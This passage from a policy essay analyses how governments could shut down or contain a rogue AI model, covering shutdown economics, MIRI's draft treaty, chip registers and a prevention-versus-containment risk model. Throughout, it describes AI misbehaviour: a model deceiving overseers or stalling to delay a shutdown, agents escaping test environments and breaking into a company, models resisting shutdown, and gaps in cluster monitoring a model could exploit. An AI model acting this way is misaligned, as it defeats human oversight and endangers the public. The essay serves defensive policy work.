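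The rule would be politically difficult to follow. Officials who acted every time the probability was exactly 5 percent would be wrong in 19 cases out of 20. The shutdowns would still break even on average, since 20 of them would cost $200 billion and the one that was needed would save $200 billion. But voters would see 19 expensive false alarms and wouldn't see the harm that the needed shutdown had prevented.

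### Waiting for better evidence

Delaying a shutdown reduces the share of harm it averts, because the model can spread in the meantime. Suppose an immediate shutdown would avert 40 percent of the harm and that this share halves every 12 hours. The probability needed to justify a shutdown is then 2.5 percent at the start, 5 percent after 12 hours, 10 percent after a day and 40 percent after two days. If officials keep waiting for stronger evidence, the probability needed may rise faster than their confidence.

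Waiting can still be right if 12 hours of investigation would settle whether the danger is real, because officials can then avoid paying for a false alarm. They could also order a hold, a 12-hour shutdown that they extend only if the investigation confirms the danger. The table compares the expected net benefit of each choice. It assumes that the hold prevents any further spread and costs $5 billion, half as much as the full shutdown, because much of the cost comes from stopping and restarting.

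| Probability of danger | Full shutdown now | Investigate first, then decide | Hold while investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$6 billion | $1.9 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3% | $2 billion | $5.7 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 6% | $14 billion | $11.4 billion | $18.7 billion |

At 3 percent, a full shutdown passes the simple rule, but both alternatives are better. The hold becomes the best choice above about 2.4 percent. This calculation somewhat overstates the hold's value, since a model that some providers miss could keep spreading during the hold, and 12 hours may not be enough to find out what happened if the logs are false.

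In November 2026, after failures at Microsoft, the FAA, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase within a few days, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98 percent certain that they were not cyberattacks. He also passed on an unnamed contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to ordinary faults, such as a software bug and a router installation, and that officials and the companies have reported no evidence of malicious AI. Taken literally, Mullin's statement left a 2 percent chance of a cyberattack. Even if that were entirely the chance of a rogue model, it would fall just short of justifying a hold under the assumptions above, while 3 percent would be enough. Officials can't base the order on a probability estimate alone, because nobody can reliably tell 2 percent from 3 percent in the first hours of a crisis.

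### Why officials might still hesitate

Many people expect the economic stakes to decide whether a broad shutdown happens. PJ Media's opinion article *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (2026) argues that more than $1 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure makes anything beyond a pause impractical. In Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, the economist Noah Smith warns that bans on building data centers would cut off the main source of American growth and damage people's retirement savings. His warning is about construction, and a shutdown of a few days would leave the buildings and chips intact. Share prices could still fall sharply if investors expected more shutdowns, and those investors would certainly complain to officials.

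American officials have nevertheless accepted large losses when the danger was plain and the decision clearly theirs. The FAA halted take-offs nationwide within hours of the November fault. A year earlier, it had ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 airports because too few air traffic controllers were working. The trade group Airlines for America (2025) estimated that the cut would cost $285 million to $580 million a day once it reached 10 percent, about the same as the low estimate for a day without AI. So cost alone probably wouldn't prevent an AI shutdown. But the FAA has a practiced procedure for halting flights and knows that grounding planes prevents mid-air collisions. Officials considering a broad AI shutdown have no comparable procedure and much less reason to believe that a shutdown would work.

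Political will for a shutdown may be strong after a disaster. PJ Media, citing Axios, reports that AI companies are rehearsing for a large incident, most likely a cyberattack, after which the public and Congress could press the government to shut the companies down. By then much of the harm would already have happened, and the shutdown would have to be justified by the harm still to come. A shutdown could therefore be easiest to order when it would achieve little.

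Growing dependence on AI raises the cost of a broad shutdown. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes security executives who warn that losing a model could disrupt business processes overnight, and that smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to rely on the same few frontier models. If the cost of a shutdown doubled every year while everything else stayed the same, the 5 percent bar would reach 40 percent after three years. The harm a rogue model could do would probably grow too, as more systems were connected to agents, and the bar would then rise more slowly because it depends on the ratio of cost to harm.

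A capable model could take advantage of all this. Colgan and colleagues point out that a system might deceive or persuade the people responsible for stopping it, and this concern is especially strong when the order to stop it is expensive. The model could benefit just by prolonging the argument, without convincing anyone that it was harmless. In the example above, 12 hours of inconclusive argument doubles the probability needed to justify a shutdown, and another 12 doubles it again. A shutdown would also be more disruptive if a hospital or utility had come to rely on the model for its daily work, whether or not the model had planned this.

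### Lowering the cost before a crisis

Targeted shutdowns are the most useful remedy because they cost much less. If stopping one model's agents costs $500 million and averts 15 percent of a $1 trillion harm, it is justified once the probability of that harm reaches about 0.33 percent. Officials should then judge a broad shutdown by what it adds. If it would cost another $9.5 billion and avert another 5 percent of the harm, the probability needed is 19 percent. A good targeted option therefore makes a broad shutdown harder to justify, and officials should normally try the targeted option first unless they don't know which model or provider is involved.

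An order can also target what models are allowed to do. When OpenAI stopped the research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, it left other inference running. A government could suspend agents with internet access and let chatbots keep answering questions. This would spare many ordinary users, but it would work only if providers could quickly separate the two kinds of use.

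For the remaining services, officials need a priority list of hospitals, emergency lines, water systems and power companies. The FAA's order stopped take-offs but let about 3,500 aircraft in the air land safely. An AI order could likewise let a hospital keep using a model to read scans if the model runs on separate machines with no outside connection. A rogue model might keep running on any exempt system, so the list should be short and those systems should be monitored most closely. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers, which is a lot for a whole industry but manageable for a few hundred hospitals.

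Restarting needs as much planning as shutting down. The FAA's halt lasted less than five hours, but disruption continued over the weekend because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. If every provider came back at once, customers would send all the requests they had postponed, and heavy traffic combined with too few servers helped bring down Microsoft 365. Anthropic restored access gradually, returning Mythos 5 to selected American organizations on June 26 and Fable 5 to everyone on July 1. OpenAI reviewed its paused research jobs one by one and gave safety work priority. Providers could rehearse both the shutdown and the restart with a small share of their customers. If practice halved the cost of a $10 billion shutdown, the probability needed to justify it would fall from 5 to 2.5 percent.

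Someone also has to confirm that a restart is safe. During its September pause, OpenAI let agents attack its defenses, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that allowed them to escape their test environments. OpenAI says it fixed those flaws. A separate review by METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, which OpenAI also reported fixing, but the two groups had not verified those fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). After a broad shutdown, an outside team should test the repairs before the riskiest systems restart.

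Compensation doesn't reduce the total loss, but it can reduce resistance from the companies that have to carry out the order. After the CrowdStrike failure, it was unclear whether customers would get anything. Verizon promised $20 to each affected customer after a network outage in January 2026, slightly more than the $17 per person estimated for the Microsoft failure. Paying 100 million users $20 each would cost $2 billion. A 1 percent levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's current sales would raise about $1.35 billion a year, enough for a $10 billion fund in seven and a half years. The fund should not compensate any developer whose negligence caused the emergency, since developers would otherwise have less reason to prevent one.

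Triggers agreed beforehand are the most direct way to deal with hesitation. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing an alert already works this way, because uncertainty leads to a pause rather than more discussion. A government could similarly have a short hold begin automatically if several providers independently confirmed that the same model's agents met the written test for loss of control. The hold would end after 12 hours unless officials reviewed the evidence and chose to extend it, which would limit the damage from a mistake like the one Anthropic alleges over Fable 5.

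## Dividing effort between prevention and containment

Every control on running a model takes money, staff and political attention that a government could instead use for prevention, which lowers the chance that developers train a dangerous model. Containment limits what such a model can do once it exists, and includes guarding its weights, denying it GPUs and shutting it down. Most governments will do some of both, so they have to decide how much of each to do and in what order.

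### The case for prevention first

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for prevention. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. He starts from the fact that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training but can run on a few.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the same institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how small a data center governments could find. They expect governments to have little trouble finding one with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, which could fall in the uncertain range. A large training run is therefore easier to detect than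 a rogue model scattered across small data centers, but some capable models can be trained with smaller runs.

The advantage also shrinks with time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a run that needs 10,000 GPUs today would need about 370 in three years. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research into more efficient training as well as training itself.

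Barnett also argues that nobody can prove a model has been completely deleted. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves snapshots along the way, so a developer that deleted every copy still couldn't prove it to a rival government. A government dealing with one cooperative company might accept weaker proof. But even a cooperative company can overlook a model, as OpenAI did with a running version of its research model.

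He also expects containment to get harder as models improve, because a model that can obtain computing capacity, copy itself and adapt to shutdown attempts might be impossible to recall. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Three of the five are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can run without people. He recommends acting early because nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is.

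How well this argument holds depends on the kind of model. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build another that could, or be modified to do either. Partial containment fails if a single hidden copy can do any of these, but if the harm grows with the number of agents, limiting the model's growth still prevents most of it.

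### What MIRI's draft treaty would do about inference

Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do it safely. Under their proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Models that predate the treaty could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

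Restrictions on training would let people keep running existing models, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers. Scher and colleagues want to act before anyone trains a dangerous model because governments would otherwise have to control inference too, which "would require more invasive measures." They consider it much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. They also concede that governments can't feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public.

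The treaty therefore assumes that existing models are safe enough to run. Barnett still assumed this in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He may be right, since an attack on one company is far from a catastrophe, but the safety margin looks thinner than it did in 2025. If the assumption is wrong, he wants governments to look for prohibited work or verify that chips run only approved models. They would also have to monitor even small clusters, which he thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

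The treaty's hardware rules would help more than its training limits against a rogue model. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would update their registers of these clusters every 90 days and announce chip transfers 14 days ahead. If inspectors couldn't verify what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

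The limit applies to memory as well as speed, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Mistral Large 4 needs 1,200 gigabytes at 8 bits, so one copy would just fit in an unmonitored cluster. An operation with 400 H100s could occupy 25 such clusters. The treaty forbids networking small clusters to get around the limit, but inspectors would have to find the clusters to enforce the ban.

Scher and colleagues also estimate how long governments would need to register clusters of each size. The last column of the table assumes 100 agents for every eight GPUs, as in the Mistral Large 4 example.

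| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Expected registration | Agents it could run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 1.25 million |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 125,000 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12,500 |
| 100 | Day 100 | 1,200 |
| 16 | Year 2 | 200 |
| 1 | Never | None, because the model doesn't fit |

The treaty text gives governments only 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, which looks too optimistic given this timetable. Even so, a register that covered clusters as small as 100 GPUs within a few months would make it much harder for a rogue model to grow in one place.

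Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI, ending the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

### The case for containment

A new training limit couldn't undo a leak or recall weights that a developer has already published. It would also leave a rogue model some room to improve, because the treaty doesn't require approval for a training run of 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could finish such a run in about a week.

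A model's ability can also rise after training, as Ord argues happens when it uses more inference compute. Caputo therefore wants regulators to monitor inference compute, data and new algorithms as well as the size of training runs. If a model becomes dangerous only when someone runs it for longer or gives it better tools, a government that prepared only for training runs would have nothing to use against it.

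Containment also works better than prevention when only some countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. By contrast, every cloud company that checks its customers removes some hardware from a rogue model's reach, whatever other companies do.

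Researchers have given containment less attention than training limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the literature has no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute. This could mean that easy improvements are still available, or that the problem is so hard that few people have found a good approach. Easy improvements seem likely for large deployments, given customer checks and operator logs, but the 16-GPU gap in the treaty makes the problem seem hard for small ones.

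*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends matching the response to the severity of the incident. It distinguishes a "nuisance rogue", which resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access to be a serious containment problem, from a sophisticated system that is deeply entrenched and fighting human control. The highest level of response to hostile systems includes splitting up or shutting down networks, denying the systems computing infrastructure, and coordinating with other countries. At the national level, the paper calls for legal authority to order emergency shutdowns and for control over who gets computing capacity in an emergency.

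It also warns that containment may only postpone a permanent loss of control while the rogue agents keep trying. A delay still helps if people use it to repair the flaws the model exploits or to find its accomplices, but it helps much less if the model is improving faster than the defenders.

### Deterrence, layered defenses and slower development

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy directed as much at rival states as at AI. They expect rivals to sabotage a state that makes a reckless bid for AI dominance, with methods ranging from cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centers. They expect this partly because a state that loses control of its AI endangers all the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

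Sabotaging a training run can't stop a model that has already been trained, and bombing a data center stops only the copies running there. The threat of sabotage may not deter the model either. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behavior, and doubts that an uncontrolled AI would. A threat could still persuade a government to stop sheltering a rogue model or to let inspectors into a data center.

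The compute security part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy is more useful here. It means tracking advanced chips and keeping smugglers from supplying them to terrorists, with the help of shipment monitoring, inventories and location features on the chips. Against a rogue model, those records would have the same uses and limits as a chip register.

Defenses against autonomous hacking agents can be arranged in four layers, which cover more than compute:

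- Delay: better security for weights, and early access to new models for defenders.
- Defend: finding and repairing flaws in the systems that agents might attack.
- Detect: sharing signs of an attack, and setting up decoy systems that attract agents.
- Disrupt: cutting agents off from compute, money and networks.

Once a model's weights have spread, only the last three layers of defense still work against it. Unlike any compute control, repairing flaws protects a hospital without anyone having to find the model. It also protects the hospital from human criminals, so the money isn't wasted if no rogue model ever appears.

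In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for slower AI development, according to the news agency ANI. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating globally. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Slower development gives defenders time and delays the point when a rogue model could steal a model better than itself, but it doesn't remove a rogue model that is already loose.

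The evaluators would be more useful against an existing model if they could see alerts and challenge a decision to continue, at least while the model ran on the developer's own servers. A pause can also help directly if it covers more than training. OpenAI's September pause included internal inference, so it stopped agents that already existed.

Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. If so, a binding agreement on the pace of AI development would give governments chip monitoring they could also use for containment. Voluntary promises between companies would probably give governments much less monitoring, since a company can slow its training without telling anyone where its chips are.

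### A model with two factors

A simple model makes the choice easier to examine:

risk = chance that someone makes a dangerous model × chance that containment fails

If prevention has a 0.2 chance of failing and containment then has a 0.7 chance of failing, the risk that both fail is 0.14. Halving either chance reduces the risk to 0.07, so a government should start with whichever is cheaper to halve. If halving the chance of failure costs $30 billion a year for prevention and $10 billion a year for containment, it should start with containment. If halving containment's chance of failure a second time would cost another $40 billion, prevention is the cheaper next step. Halving each chance once would cost $40 billion a year in total and reduce the risk to 0.035.

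The comparison looks different in percentage points. Lowering the chance that someone makes the model from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the risk by 0.07, while lowering the chance of containment failure from 0.7 to 0.6 cuts it by only 0.02. Since the choice of unit can favor either side, it is more useful to compare how much the same amount of money spent on each would reduce the product of the two probabilities.

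Measures that serve both prevention and containment do well in this model. If a chip register lowered each factor by 20 percent, the risk would fall from 0.14 to 0.09, a 36 percent reduction.

Once a dangerous model exists, the first factor is 1 and the risk is 0.7. Prevention can no longer lower the risk from that model, but halving the chance of containment failure lowers it to 0.35. Containment is probably easier against a modest model than a very capable one, so the next table compares an existing dangerous model with a stronger one that nobody has made yet. It assumes that better containment halves the chance of failure against the existing model but barely changes it against the stronger one.

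| | Existing model | Stronger future model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone makes it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that containment fails today | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Chance that containment fails after improvements | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Risk today | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Risk with better prevention (0.2 becomes 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.095 |
| Risk with better containment | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Better containment halves the risk from the existing model, and better prevention does the same for the stronger future model. With these numbers, prevention is worth more if the future model would do at least 1.8 times as much harm as the existing one. Someone who fears human extinction from a future model will therefore put prevention first even though a dangerous model already exists, while someone who expects both models to do similar damage will put containment first.

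The existing model may also become harder to contain as people find better ways to run it or as it adapts to the controls. If its chance of escaping containment rises toward 0.95 while the government prepares, improvements that would have cut the risk by 0.15 might cut it by only 0.05. Containing an existing model therefore reduces the risk most when it starts early.

### What the model leaves out

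This risk model treats containment as either a success or a failure, but keeping a rogue model at five agents falls between the two. It also treats the factors as independent, though developers who trusted the new containment measures might take more risks. If the chance that someone makes a dangerous model doubled to 0.4 as a result, halving the chance of containment failure to 0.35 would leave the risk at 0.14, the same as without the spending.

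Prevention can have a similar side effect. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance. If a ban halved the chance that someone makes the model, from 0.2 to 0.1, but the hidden chips raised the chance that containment fails from 0.7 to 0.9, the risk would be 0.09. That is higher than the 0.07 without stockpiling, but still lower than the 0.14 without a ban.

There may also be more than one dangerous model. If five developers each have an independent 14 percent risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 53 percent. Halving each developer's risk reduces that chance to 30 percent. Rules that cover all developers and containment tools that work against any model both become more valuable as the number of developers grows.

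Finally, the model leaves out what people lose through the controls, such as privacy, useful research and the benefits of the AI that a ban prevents. No one knows the true probabilities, so it is safer to choose measures that look good across a wide range of estimates than to find the best plan for one guess.

### Measures that hold up under most assumptions

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements and sorts those for controlled facilities into five groups. One group, auditing declared training runs, is of little use against a model that already exists. Three others (verifying what chips are doing, limiting what they can do and approving their work in advance) can also apply to inference. The last, moving chips into monitored facilities, supports the other four.

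The judgments in the next table are rough. "Most" means that a measure is worth having whether or not a dangerous model exists, even without a treaty, and that its cost would be acceptable if the danger turned out to be small.

| Measure | Use for prevention | Use for containment | Assumptions under which it is worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong security for weights | Little | High until a leak | Most |
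| Inventories of internal agents, with outside evaluators | Can expose a dangerous model early | High on the developer's servers | Most |
| Chip register and inspections of large sites | High | Limits large deployments | Most |
| Customer checks from 64 GPUs | Can reveal a hidden training run | Limits growth | Most |
| Emergency contacts and narrow isolation orders | None | High once someone finds the machines | Most |
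| Repairing flaws in hospitals and utilities | None | Reduces the harm | Most |
| Limit on training compute | High | Only against a successor | Dangerous models still need large runs, and rival states comply |
| Monitoring of all clusters above 16 GPUs | High | Leaves little more than single copies | A few copies could cause a catastrophe |
| Expiring chip licenses | Some | Some, mainly against front companies and smugglers | Enough years remain to replace old chips |
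| Broad shutdown | None | Uncertain | Targeted orders fail, and the harm averted exceeds the cost |

The uncertain measures may still be important. If Barnett is right about the danger, a training limit may do more good than everything above it in the table. But a government that adopts one alone, or too late, could suffer most of the drawbacks and get little of the benefit.

### An order for a government with few staff

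The number of inspectors needed depends mostly on the size of the smallest site the government wants to cover. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Placing two at each of ten leading developers and cloud companies would take 20 people. About 6 million H100-equivalents lie outside the five hyperscalers. Assigning two inspectors to each cluster would take 12,000 people if all of those chips were in clusters of 1,000, and 750,000 if they were in clusters of 16. These are upper limits, since much of that capacity is in larger sites, but a small office would still have to start with the largest sites.

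A reasonable order would be:

1. **Secure the leading developers.** They are few, and nobody can reverse a leak. The office should check the security of the weights, who can stop internal agents, and whether outsiders can see the alerts.
2. **Set up an emergency desk.** It would collect incident reports, keep contacts for the large clouds and data centers, and rehearse narrow isolation orders. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* also recommends dedicated teams and resources in place before an emergency. It warns that models learn from public discussions of how to detect them, so the desk should keep its detection rules private.
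3. **Register chips, largest sites first.** Each month adds chips that someone will have to find later, and Barnett considers lost track of hardware difficult to recover. He also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them to cloud services, which would keep the register short.
4. **Require customer checks from 64 GPUs.** Providers would do most of the work, and the office would audit a sample. Moving small buyers to the cloud makes these checks more important, because a rogue model could rent there too.
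5. **Develop controls for new chips.** Engineers at national laboratories can do this while the office handles the earlier steps.

Other agencies should do the work that doesn't depend on this office. Those that already regulate hospitals and power companies can help them fix security flaws from the first day. Diplomats can start talks on training limits and inspections right away, because an agreement will take longer than any domestic step. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with hotlines between American and Chinese officials and shared information about large data centers, which would both also help if a rogue model crossed a border.

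If investigators already suspect that a copy has escaped, the emergency desk should come first, even if its contact list is incomplete. Two people who can reach the largest cloud providers that night would do more against that copy than a register finished a year later. Protecting the developer's remaining weights would come next, because the escaped model may try to obtain a newer version.
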